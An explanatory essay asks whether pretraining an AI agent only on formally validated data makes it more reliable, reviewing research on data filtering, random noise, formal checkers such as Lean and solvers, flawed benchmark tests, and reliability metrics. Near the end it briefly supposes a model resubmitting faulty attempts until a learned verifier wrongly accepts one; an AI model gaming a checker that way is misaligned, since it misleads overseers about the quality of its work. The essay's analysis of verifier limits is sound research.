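# Does pretraining an agent only on formally validated data make its later behaviour more reliable?

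## What does the claim say, and what would test it?

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Web text contains false statements, broken code and arithmetic errors. A common intuition is that an agent would behave more reliably if its developers first trained it on material without such mistakes, so that it learned sound rules before it encountered messy data. The strictest version requires formal validation, meaning that a mechanical checker, such as a parser, type checker, proof assistant or test suite, must accept each item before it is used for training.

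### From text to agent

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually follows. The quantity that training lowers is the loss,

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the token at position t. A confident right prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. If a corpus repeats a false sentence often, predicting it well lowers the loss just as predicting a true one does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accordingly describe the result of pretraining, called a base model, as an approximation to the distribution of its training text.

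A base model continues text but does not dependably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant through further training on example conversations (fine-tuning) and through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Developers often hope that this stage will also reduce hallucinations (plausible falsehoods). Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. The behaviour a user sees therefore depends on post-training as well as on the pretraining data, and post-training can add faults of its own.

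An agent is a model that can act. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe tool-using agents as systems that look things up, operate other software, keep a record of earlier steps, plan several steps ahead and change things on a computer or in the physical world. Each action changes what the agent reads at the next step. An agent's reliability also depends on more than the model. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component has obviously failed, and cleaner pretraining data would probably not have helped.

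### Three claims in one

The intuition combines the claims that cleaner data are better, that developers should use only validated data, and that validated data should come first. A small invented example shows how one of these claims can hold without the others.

Suppose a developer wants an agent that maintains configuration files in JSON, a strict text format in which one missing comma can make a whole file unreadable. The developer has 1,000 documents, and a parser accepts 900 of them. Of the 100 rejects, 60 are fragments left by incomplete copying. The other 40 are forum posts in which one person shows a broken file and another points out the missing comma. A validated-only rule makes the data cleaner by removing the 60 fragments, but it also removes the 40 forum posts, which are the only documents that show what a broken file looks like and how to fix it. Under a validated-first rule,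 the developer keeps all 1,000 documents and trains on the 900 before the 100.

When a user gives the agent a broken file, not having trained on the fragments may help it, and not having trained on the repairs may hurt it. The order of the training data may make no difference, if later documents overwrote whatever the model learned early. Someone could consistently believe that cleaner data are better without believing that the rejected files were worthless or that order matters. A study in which filtering web text improves a model is therefore no evidence about order, and a study of order, long known in machine learning as curriculum learning, is no evidence that the rejected files were worthless. The 900 files may also contain errors even though the parser accepted them, since a file with perfect commas can still have the wrong server address.

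The strict claim is that an agent will behave more reliably if it is pretrained only on formally validated data and encounters messy data afterwards.

### The argument and its premises

The case for the strict claim needs something like these four premises:

1. Early learning lasts. What a model learns at the start survives the training that follows.
2. Invalid examples install invalid rules. A model that reads mistakes learns to make them.
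3. Errors build on one another, so that a small early fault grows into a large later one.
4. Valid examples alone teach all the rules needed.

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, asserts a claim similar to premise 1 about harmful content: once pretraining has embedded it, later safety training gives only brittle protection. An experimenter can test the premise by training models on different data first, then training them all on the same long run of ordinary text and checking whether the difference fades. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) ran this kind of test in *Logic Before Language*. They generated logical derivations from 247 inference-rule patterns, working backwards from a conclusion to its premises so that each step follows by rule, and trained a small model on about 2.5 billion tokens of them. They then kept the model's inner layers, replaced its vocabulary and trained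 it on roughly 100 billion tokens of web text. Their comparison models had either no first stage or a different one, made of nested brackets or of operations such as sorting. This comparison can show that a first stage has a lasting effect, but not that validity causes it, because the brackets and sorted lists also follow rules. Testing the effect of validity would require another model that starts on the same derivations with some steps made invalid.

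Testing premise 2 requires varying only the kind of mistake. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built collections of 5,000 mathematical problems in which each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one collection the errors are random; in another they all follow a single false rule for each type of problem. If an error can take N forms, a model that merely copies frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong form only 0.5/N, so comparing the right answer with a single wrong form would make the model appear to favour the truth. Krestnikov therefore compares the right answer with all possible wrong forms added together, which gives a frequency-copying model a score of exactly one half. On the main collections, the right answer had an advantage only against random errors, and only in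 the largest of the four model sizes first tested, at 86 million parameters. So the premise may be true of systematic errors and largely false of random noise.

Premise 3 can be read in two ways. The first is that a wrong rule learned early in training might distort what the model learns next, which an experimenter could test by planting false rules at different points in training. The second is that an early mistake during use might lead to later ones. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, attributes this to exposure bias, in which the model always continues from the given text in training but from its own output in use, so one error can set off a chain of others. An experimenter could test this by planting a mistake midway through a task and comparing the agent's later errors with those in an undisturbed run. But the second reading provides little support for the strict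 claim, because such chains can occur even in a model trained on flawless text, and the survey traces them partly to a lack of corrective feedback.

Premise 4 looks the weakest in theory. Suppose the true rule is "multiples of four" and a learner has settled on "even numbers". Valid examples such as 4, 8, 12 and 16 will never contradict the learner's rule, but a single item marked as wrong, such as 6, refutes it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) makes this point about any learner whose rule is too broad. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues prove a related result about detecting errors in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). Their detector receives an endless stream of correct statements and must decide whether a language model ever produces an incorrect one. For most collections of possible languages, no method succeeds from correct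 examples alone. Cleaner data would not help, because the proof already assumes uncorrupted data and unlimited computing power. If the detector also receives wrong examples labelled as wrong, a method exists for every countable collection.

Karbasi and colleagues cite a theorem by Kleinberg and Mullainathan under which a learner given only valid examples can eventually generate new valid ones. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for an agent that only has to write than for one that must also notice when something has gone wrong. But the theorem describes an idealised learner in the long run, and Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining on error-free text would still yield a model that makes errors. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. One test of the premise would be to train matched models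 with and without labelled mistakes, then compare how well they produce, judge and repair work.

A test of the whole claim would need at least four copies of one model, each given the same amount of training. The first is trained on validated items, then on ordinary text. The second is trained on the same material shuffled together, to isolate the effect of order. The third is trained like the first, but with errors planted in the validated items, to isolate the effect of validity. The fourth is trained only on validated items. All the copies then go through the same post-training and agent tasks. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so the available evidence bears on the premises one at a time.

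### What counts as reliable

Reliability is usually measured by accuracy on a benchmark, which leaves out much of it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Pan and colleagues add recoverability. Five measures matter most for the question of pretraining data.

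| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Count the tasks that the agent completes correctly under ordinary conditions |
| Accuracy under distribution shift | Change the conditions away from those of training and compare with ordinary accuracy |
| Recovery | Plant a mistake or a tool failure midway and count the runs that still end well |
| Consistency | Repeat each task several times and compare the outcomes |
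| Conduct after post-training | Give the finished agent real permissions and rules, then count breaches and grade their severity |

Rabanser and colleagues approximate shifted conditions by rewording instructions, renaming data fields and making tools fail with a probability of 0.2. They divide the resulting accuracy by the ordinary accuracy and cap the ratio at one. A test of recovery should count it as a success when an agent notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the task to a person, as Pan and colleagues argue.

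Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and average the scores over tasks. Suppose two agents each have 90% accuracy on ten tasks. An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten on every task scores 0.64, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth scores 1. A user can learn not to give the second agent the tenth task, but no such precaution works with the first, which can fail on any task. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. They used two benchmarks, each with one software set-up, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a training recipe that raises accuracy still needs separate evidence that it improves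 reliability.

The table omits held-out loss, the average prediction error on text kept out of training, although pretraining studies routinely report it. Held-out loss weights every token equally, so a wrong word in a greeting can raise it as much as a wrong word in a command that deletes files. It is also measured with the correct preceding text supplied at every step, and a working agent has no such guarantee. If the held-out text is messy, a model that predicts its flaws well scores better, so the measure would penalise a model trained on clean data for reasons unrelated to reliability.

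In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, two models with equal held-out loss differed in skill. The model that began training on logical derivations and the one that began on brackets both finished with a perplexity of 11.074 (perplexity is a rescaled form of held-out loss, and lower is better). On 17 language tasks, the first averaged 87.4% and the second 80.3%. The model that began with sorting and similar operations had a better perplexity than the model with no such first stage (11.088 against 11.183) but a slightly lower task score (76.8% against 77.3%). The researchers kept only tasks on which at least one model with a first stage reached 80%, which may widen some of these gaps. The tasks also measure only accuracy.

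### Who defends the strict claim?

Apparently nobody has made the full claim in print, though Elon Musk has come close in public. Ngo reported in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite human knowledge* (2025) that Musk planned to have his company's model correct the whole body of human knowledge and then retrain on the result, because there is "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". This is a plan rather than an argument, and a language model would check the data, not a formal validator. European law also favours error-free data. The European Commission's *Article 10* page, from the EU's AI Act, requires data sets for high-risk systems to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", a qualifier that was not in the original proposal.

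*Reasoning Core* (2026), a software library, comes closer in practice. It generates symbolic problems for pretraining and uses external solvers to verify the answers. Researchers could use these problems to test the strict claim, but *Reasoning Core* does not argue that a model should be pretrained on nothing else.

The nearest published proposal is Young's iterative corpus curation. It trains a model on the corpus, has the model score every document against a written statement of what is acceptable, removes the documents that score badly, and repeats with a new model trained on what remains. Because each round only removes documents, the process must eventually stop, at which point the model trained on the remaining corpus approves of every document in it. If each round removes a share p of the remaining harmful text, then (1 − p)ⁿ of it is left after n rounds. Repetition still helps if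 later rounds catch a smaller share. For example, if the first round catches 80% of the harmful text and the second catches half of the rest, 10% is left. An earlier blog post, *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, suggested filtering and revising pretraining text by stated principles. Neither publication tested its proposal.

These guarantees are weaker than they look, since an empty corpus would also count as self-approving. Young's limit on the loss of useful material also fails as stated. Suppose 10 of 100 harmful documents are also useful, and the filter removes only those 10. The formula allows for the loss of one useful document, but the filter has removed ten. The limit holds only if the filter removes nothing harmless and removes dual-use documents no more often than other harmful ones.

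The proposal also differs from the strict claim because it removes harmful text rather than invalid text. It keeps whatever the model does not flag, whereas formal validation would reject whatever a checker does not accept. Young reports no experiments and concedes that a model trained on clean text might fail to recognise harmful text, but guesses that such text would stand out as an anomaly. The result of Karbasi and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that guess, although a written standard gives the model information that their detector lacks.

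Yoshua Bengio favours labelling doubtful text over deleting it. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he proposes writing "X is true" for statements such as proven theorems and "someone wrote X" for tweets and even claims in scientific papers. The model still trains on the doubtful text but learns to distinguish it from established facts. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded, combines this labelling with a different training target, which is calibrated probabilities that statements are true.

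The practical objection to the strict claim is that nobody can obtain fully clean data. If a corpus contains a billion bad documents, a filter that misses one in 100,000 of them still lets 10,000 through, and a model that can learn from rare examples may learn from those. Some faults, such as flattery, may not be found in any single document that a filter could remove. Young similarly worries that a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial might each pass review but together enable something dangerous.

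One reply is to accept a less capable system for the sake of reliability, and have the agent decline to act when it is unsure. Another is to generate the training data instead of cleaning found text, as Cheng and colleagues and *Reasoning Core* do. This makes errors rare by construction, but the data cover only what someone has been able to write down as rules.

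## How much of what an agent must learn can be formally validated?

The strict claim requires a mechanical checker to accept every item of pretraining data. A checker compares an item with a written specification, such as a grammar, a set of tests or the statement of a theorem, so it can validate only material for which somebody has written one. Even then, the result can be wrong if the specification doesn't match what its author meant. Code and mathematics partly meet the need for a specification, but most of what people write does not.

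### Five kinds of checker

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and gets one that also drops duplicates, so that 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3. All five common kinds of checker could accept this function.

| Checker | What acceptance guarantees | How the faulty function can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Parser or schema | The text follows the rules of its format | The code is grammatical |
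| Type checker | Each operation receives the kind of data it expects, whatever the input | A list of numbers goes in and a list of numbers comes out |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected result on the tested inputs | No test list contains a repeated number |
| Solver | No counterexample to the stated property exists within the stated limits | The stated property is only that the output is in order |
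| Proof assistant | The stated theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, for lists of any length | The theorem also mentions only the order |

The table runs only roughly from weakest to strongest, because a type checker guarantees something weak about every input, while a test suite guarantees something stronger about a few. A better test would catch the fault, as would a theorem requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but somebody has to think of that requirement first.

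A solver searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. To check an inference, a researcher uses it to look for a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, in which a model must decide whether C follows from the premises "if A then B", "if B then C" and A. The model's first step derives B from A and "if A then B". The solver finds no counterexample, so the step is valid. The second step derives C from B and "if A then B". The solver finds a counterexample, in which A and B are true and C is false, so the step is invalid. The model should have cited "if B then C", but checking only the final answer would have missed the error, because C does follow from the original premises.

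A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks a whole argument written in a formal language. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) explains that a theorem in Lean is a type and its proof is an expression, so checking the proof means checking that the expression has that type. One short proof can cover infinitely many cases. The paper's example defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number, defines addition step by step, and proves that 0 + n = n for every n.

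### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean cannot tell whether a theorem expresses what its author intended. Take the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. A correct formal version states that for every number n there is a number p that is both greater than n and prime:

∀ n, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Prime(p)

Now suppose a translator writes an arrow, meaning "if … then", in place of the symbol for "and":

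∀ n, ∃ p, p > n → Prime(p)

"There are infinitely many primes" could be mistranslated into Lean as a statement that for every n there is some p such that, if p is greater than n, then p is prime. A proof can simply set p equal to n. The condition is then false, because n is not greater than itself, and in logic an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would accept this proof, although it uses no facts about primes. The same proof would work for a similar mistranslation of the false claim that there are infinitely many even primes (2 is the only one). A data set that pairs English statements with accepted Lean proofs could therefore include a false English statement with a valid proof.

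Similar mistakes happen in practice. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, trained models to check their own reasoning with a solver as they worked. One test problem was to find the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27, which is 8 + 9 + 10, but the model answered 81, which is not a cube. Its solver script tested whether 3 × 27³ is the cube of a multiple of three, which has no bearing on the problem. The solver correctly found that it is not, but the model ignored the result and kept its answer.

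To build their training data, Cao and colleagues had a language model split solutions with correct answers into steps, write a formal check for each step and predict what the check would output. They then ran the checks. In 59.55% of 9,162 solutions, every output matched the prediction. In another 25%, either a second model judged the differences harmless or the wording of the solution could be repaired to fit. The researchers discarded the remaining 15%. On a sample of 103 solutions, the share with a full match ranged from 48.5% to 68.9% depending on which model wrote the checks and predictions, with DeepSeek-V3.2 the lowest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest. These rates measure only how well the model predicted the outputs, so a check that tests the wrong thing, like the one about cubes, can still count as a match.

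Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, came closer to measuring agreement in meaning. They had a model write each step of a proof in both English and Lean, and labelled the English step according to whether Lean accepted the Lean version. A second model reviewed the results. To audit the labels, they gave 100 of the English proofs to Claude Opus 5 without the labels, and it returned a usable answer for 99. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Apparently, the mathematics in those 20 was sound and the Lean version was at fault.

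The researchers therefore removed the categories of failure that came mostly from the Lean code. Even in the two largest categories they kept, the judge considered 26 of 60 flagged steps sound. The judge was a language model from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs, so it may have missed the same errors they did. If the audit is roughly right, a rule that accepted only proofs validated by this method would let in few bad proofs but discard many good ones.

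Cao and colleagues report that a formal check disproved 39.3% of the steps in solutions that reached the right answer. They take this as evidence that models often get right answers through bad logic. But some of those steps were probably sound and badly translated into formal language, especially since the rate for solutions with wrong answers was only 52.4%.

Human review does not reliably remove such errors either. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real software problems, screened by people, in which a test suite decides whether a model's repair is correct. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 of them in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole collection is probably much lower, because the audit covered problems that models often failed, and flawed tests can cause such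 failures. If the other 362 problems had no flaws, the rate would be about 16%. FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can grade, also contained many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, describes a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

### How researchers make validated data

One method is to generate problems with a program, as *Reasoning Core* does in areas such as planning, logic, grammar, cause and effect, and equations. A planning engine checks the plans, for instance, and a theorem prover checks the logic. A single setting controls difficulty by changing features such as proof length or the number of variables. The developers released 10 million pretraining examples, about 5 billion tokens, which took roughly three days to generate on 48 processor threads. They warn that a small share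 may still be wrong, for example because a problem's English wording does not match its formal specification.

Another method is to let a model attempt problems and have a formal tool label each step. Kamoi et al. and Lafuente-Mercado et al. both use it to train verifiers, models that judge whether each step in a solution is correct. Kamoi et al.'s method, FoVer, produced 40,000 labelled steps. The solver Z3 labelled the steps in logic problems, and Isabelle labelled those in formal proofs about school-level word problems.

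LeanPRM is larger, with 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps. It began with about 17,800 theorem statements that other people or programs had already written in Lean, so the researchers didn't have to do the hardest part of the translation. They wanted proofs with mistakes, so they hid Lean's output from the model that wrote the proofs. With that output, the model would have repaired its mistakes or abandoned the proof. The checks were imperfect, and the researchers found one training proof labelled correct that contained "sorry", which Lean lets a user write in place of a missing step.

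The FoVer and LeanPRM data sets both depend on wrong steps. Half of the FoVer steps are incorrect, as are 4,264 of the LeanPRM proofs. The researchers used formal tools to label these errors, but training only on validated data would mean using the same tools to remove them.

### Does it help with ordinary language?

Kamoi and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on the FoVer steps and tested them on solutions written in English. On ProcessBench, a test in which people have marked the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, the models' scores rose from 67.4 to 77.3 and from 75.9 to 85.8. The score is the percentage chance that a model rates a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50. When the models chose the best of seven solutions, the average gains on logic and mathematics were only 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points.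 All these gains are measured against the same models before training, so some of the improvement may come from practice at judging steps rather than from formal labels.

In a fairer comparison, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave copies of a 4-billion-parameter model the same amount of training on either LeanPRM or PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels from human annotators. The LeanPRM version did better on four of five benchmarks. On Olympiad-level proofs graded by people, it scored 66.4 against 57.0, where guessing would give 50. It scored lower on ProcessBench, 74.9 against 83.0. A third copy practised solving mathematical problems and did not become a better verifier, so mathematical practice alone does not explain the gains. But the researchers did not have a language model label the same proofs, so the advantage may come partly from training on proofs rather than from Lean's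 accuracy.

The practical benefit is also modest so far. When the LeanPRM verifier chose among 16 attempts at an Olympiad-level problem, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. On the grading task, the small verifier scored 66.4, while commercial models with no special training scored between 81 and 85.

Cao and colleagues report a bigger effect from training on solutions with formal checks. The model trained with the checks averaged 49.8% on six benchmarks, against 36.3% for one trained on the same problems without them. But the first model could also run a solver during the test, so the comparison combines the effects of the training data and the tool.

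All of this training took place after pretraining. *Reasoning Core* tests pretraining more directly, but on a very small scale. It trained models of 56 million parameters from scratch on half a billion tokens of ordinary text, plus varying amounts of symbolic data. The symbolic data lowered prediction error on answers to reasoning questions and, slightly, on ordinary text. The best mixture was about one-third symbolic. However, models given more symbolic data also got more training in total, and the experiment measured prediction error rather than correct answers. None of these four projects trained a model on validated data alone.

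### How much of a corpus could pass?

Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contained 82,847 definitions and 161,483 theorems in late 2024, according to Yang and colleagues. At a generous 500 tokens each, they would total about 120 million tokens. Alibaba reported pretraining its Qwen3 models (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens, so Mathlib would make up roughly three tokens per million in a corpus of that size. The library has grown since then and other formal proofs exist, but a hundred times as much formal data would still make up only 0.03% of the corpus.

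Generating enough formally validated data is easier than covering everything an agent must learn. At the speed that *Reasoning Core* reports, a thousand 48-thread machines could generate 36 trillion tokens in about three weeks. But those tokens would consist of planning problems, logical deductions and equations, and an agent trained only on them would know nothing about medicine, for example, or how to apologise to a customer.

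Code that has passed tests is harder to count, because a test suite may exercise only part of a program. An upper limit on the share of data that could be validated is easier to estimate. Meta reported that about 17% of the pretraining tokens for Llama 3 (2024) were code and about 25% were mathematics and reasoning text. Even if a checker could accept all of both, which is very optimistic because most mathematical text is in ordinary language, more than half of the corpus would have no formal check beyond spelling or file format.

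*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies training data by what can check it. Programs can check final answers, code and formal proofs. A simulated environment can check whether an agent's actions produced the required result, such as a changed file or a completed purchase. Medical advice, factual accuracy and safety often have no deterministic checker, so data sets rely on recorded judgements by people or models. A program can compare a factual claim with a database, but this check is reliable only if the database is correct.

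Sometimes only part of an agent's task can be formally validated. If an office assistant moves a meeting with a client, a program can confirm that the new calendar entry is valid and does not overlap with another. But no formal checker can confirm that the message to the client was tactful, or that the assistant should have asked its user before moving the meeting.

A developer might fill the gap with learned verifiers. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many labelled examples such a verifier needs. If there are H candidate verifiers and one of them is perfect, then

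(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough to find one with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, a 1% error rate and 99% confidence, this is about 1,840 examples.

The guarantee applies only to reasoning from the same source as the examples, and it no longer holds if a model keeps rewriting its work until the verifier accepts it. If a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of faulty attempts and its mistakes are independent, a model that submits 100 faulty attempts has a 63% chance of having at least one accepted. Balcan and colleagues show that a stronger verifier, which on most problems accepts no faulty reasoning, can also be learned under certain conditions. But it has to learn from solutions guaranteed to be correct, and nobody can guarantee that for questions of tact or good judgement.

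## Does cleaner pretraining text give a better model?

Formal checkers can accept very little of what people write, so developers clean most pretraining text with cruder methods. They delete garbled pages, remove duplicates and keep the pages that most resemble good writing. How much this helps depends on what they remove, and gibberish seems to be one of the least harmful things to leave in.

### Random noise

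Web crawlers pick up gibberish when they decode a page wrongly or reach a site that nobody maintains. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* by adding strings of random tokens to OpenWebText, a dataset of about 8 billion tokens of web text, so that noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They trained a copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, on each mixture and measured its loss on held-out clean text.

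The loss was 0.2% higher with 5% noise than with none, and about 1% higher with 20% noise. Part of the increase arose because every model trained for the same number of steps, so the one with 20% noise got a fifth less clean text. The gap was smaller between models trained on equal amounts of clean text.

They also froze each model and trained a small classifier on its internal representations to sort film reviews, customer reviews and newsgroup posts. Average accuracy over four such tasks barely changed between models.

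| Noise in pretraining | Accuracy with a linear classifier | Accuracy with a small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 1% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| 5% | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5%, clustered | 69.8% | 71.1% |

In the last row, the noise tokens cluster around the middle of the vocabulary list instead of spreading over all of it. That model had a lower held-out loss than the one with 5% ordinary noise, but its accuracy with the linear classifier was 1.4 points lower. Ru and colleagues take this as a warning that lower loss does not guarantee better performance. But the drop disappears with the neural network, so it is weak evidence that clustered noise did lasting harm.

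On Wikipedia articles and scientific papers from arXiv, the models trained with added noise had a lower loss than the model trained on clean text. Under the strict claim, the clean model should have had the lower loss, because clean training is supposed to carry over better to unfamiliar material. Ru and colleagues suggest that noise might make a model more robust, but they do not explain the result, and it comes from small models.

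Their explanation for the small overall effect starts from a formula for the mixed data:

P_mixed = α P_noise + (1 − α) P_clean,

where α is the share of noise. They assume that no opening could belong to both sources, since real documents do not begin with gibberish. The best prediction after a clean opening is then the same as if the noise did not exist. A model has to learn only one more thing, which is that after gibberish almost any token may follow, and further training on the noise has little else to teach it.

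A model of limited size might still sacrifice some accuracy on clean text to do better on noise. Suppose it gives up a probability ε on the right token in clean text and gains ε/k in noise. Because noise is so hard to predict, k is very large and the exchange is a bad one. Ru and colleagues prove that it cannot lower the total loss while

α ≤ k·p_noise / (p_clean + k·p_noise),

where each p is the typical probability that a model trained only on clean text gives to the right token. The proof describes the best model that training could reach. It does not show that training will get there.

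### When noise makes training fail

Training sometimes diverges, meaning that the loss climbs and does not come back down. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether noisy data causes this in models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. They ran each set-up with 20 random seeds because identical set-ups can end differently by chance.

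No run diverged on clean data at any model size. At 540 million parameters, no run diverged at 30% noise either, but all 20 did at 70%. With a 35-layer model of 2.5 billion parameters, three of 20 runs (15%) diverged at only 5% noise. That result is weak evidence on its own. If three of 40 runs were going to diverge regardless of noise, and half the runs had noisy data, all three would be noisy runs about 12% of the time. The steady rise in divergence with more noise and more layers is better evidence.

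These results differ from those of Ru and colleagues partly because the noise was different. Ru and colleagues drew their tokens from the whole vocabulary, while Zhang and colleagues used only five tokens in their main experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that noise from a smaller set of tokens caused more divergence, but which five tokens they chose made almost no difference. Real noise can also use a small set of tokens, as in the long strings of digits and letters that software uses to identify files.

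They also inserted the noise between the tokens of ordinary documents, which caused more divergence than overwriting tokens did. Insertion violates the assumption in Ru and colleagues' proof that meaningful text and noise have different openings. Adding layers raised the failure rate far more than widening them, and the smaller GPT-2 has only 12 layers.

These results are hard to apply to commercial training because the experiments used a higher learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Zhang and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0185, defined for a model of width 256 and scaled down for wider ones. Under the usual form of that scaling rule, the inner layers of a model 4,096 wide would train at about 0.0012. Meta reported a peak rate of 0.0003 for the Llama 3 model of that width. At that lower rate, 5% noise would probably cause fewer failures. But the largest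 commercial models are much deeper than 35 layers and train on trillions of tokens, while these runs used only about 5 billion.

Developers can also prevent divergence without cleaning the data. The diverging runs had very large attention scores, the numbers that determine how much one token influences the processing of another. QK-layernorm rescales the quantities used to compute these scores. With it, none of the runs of the 540-million-parameter model diverged, even at 70% noise, though clean data still gave the lowest loss. The size of the scores also helps to diagnose a failed run. Failures from noise appeared once the largest score passed about 1,800, while failures from an excessive learning rate appeared only above about 4,000.

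Divergence is a reason to clean data, but it doesn't show that noise teaches an agent bad habits. A diverged run is an obvious failure, so the developer restarts it and never releases the resulting model. Random noise also contains no false rule to learn, unlike systematic errors, which a later section covers.

### Valid text can be junk

The largest damage in any of these experiments came from text with no visible flaws. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of invented people, each with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They estimated how many bits of this information a model stored. A well-trained model stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

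The researchers then diluted the useful biographies with junk. Seven-eighths of the training text described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared and few of whom appeared more than once. The useful biographies still appeared 100 times each, so the training run was eight times as long. Even so, the model stored as little as one-twentieth as much of the useful information. For a model with 100 million parameters, a twentyfold drop would be from about 100 million bits to 5 million.

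Repeating the useful facts more often recovered much of the loss. When they appeared 300, 600 or 1,000 times, the shortfall shrank to a factor of 3, 1.5 or 1.3 respectively. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm.

Random noise probably has a different effect because a model can easily distinguish gibberish from useful text. A junk biography looks exactly like a useful one, and it contains new facts that would lower the loss if the model could store them. Training therefore keeps pushing the model to store facts that will never come up again.

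Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the shortfall from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, with nothing to indicate what the token meant. With 300 appearances of each fact, the shortfall vanished. They suggest that developers could do the same with real text by putting the name of the website, such as wikipedia.org, in front of each page. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues tried a similar method, putting web addresses before the text for most of training. A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinarily trained one while using a third less data.

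This weakens the strict claim, because a formal checker would accept every junk biography. The dates are real and no statement contradicts another, so a validated-only rule would keep the impurity that did the most harm here. The remedy also removed no text, which gives some support to Bengio's preference for labelling text over deleting it, though the token marked useful facts and Bengio wants to mark true ones.

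### How a quality filter chooses text

Developers filter web text mainly for usefulness. They train a small model, called a quality classifier, on examples of pages they want and don't want. They then use it to score every page in the corpus and keep the pages that score above a threshold.

Microsoft's phi-1 (2023) made the approach famous. Its developers had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples by their educational value for programming students, then trained a classifier to predict the ratings. A model with 350 million parameters solved about 12% of the problems on a programming test after training on unfiltered code and about 18% after training on filtered code. The full phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 50.6%, an unusually high score for a model of its size at the time. But it had also trained on textbooks and exercises written by another model, so filtering explains only part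 of that score.

Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu (2024) applied the same idea to general web pages. Llama 3 rated about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the developers trained a classifier on those ratings. They kept the pages it scored 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Training a model on the filtered pages instead of unfiltered ones raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

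DCLM (2024), a project for comparing data sets, used a simpler classifier called fastText, which scores a page by its words and word pairs. The classifier learned to tell ordinary web pages from good examples, which were answers written to train chatbots and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. DCLM kept the top-scoring 10% of pages, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 64% on MMLU.

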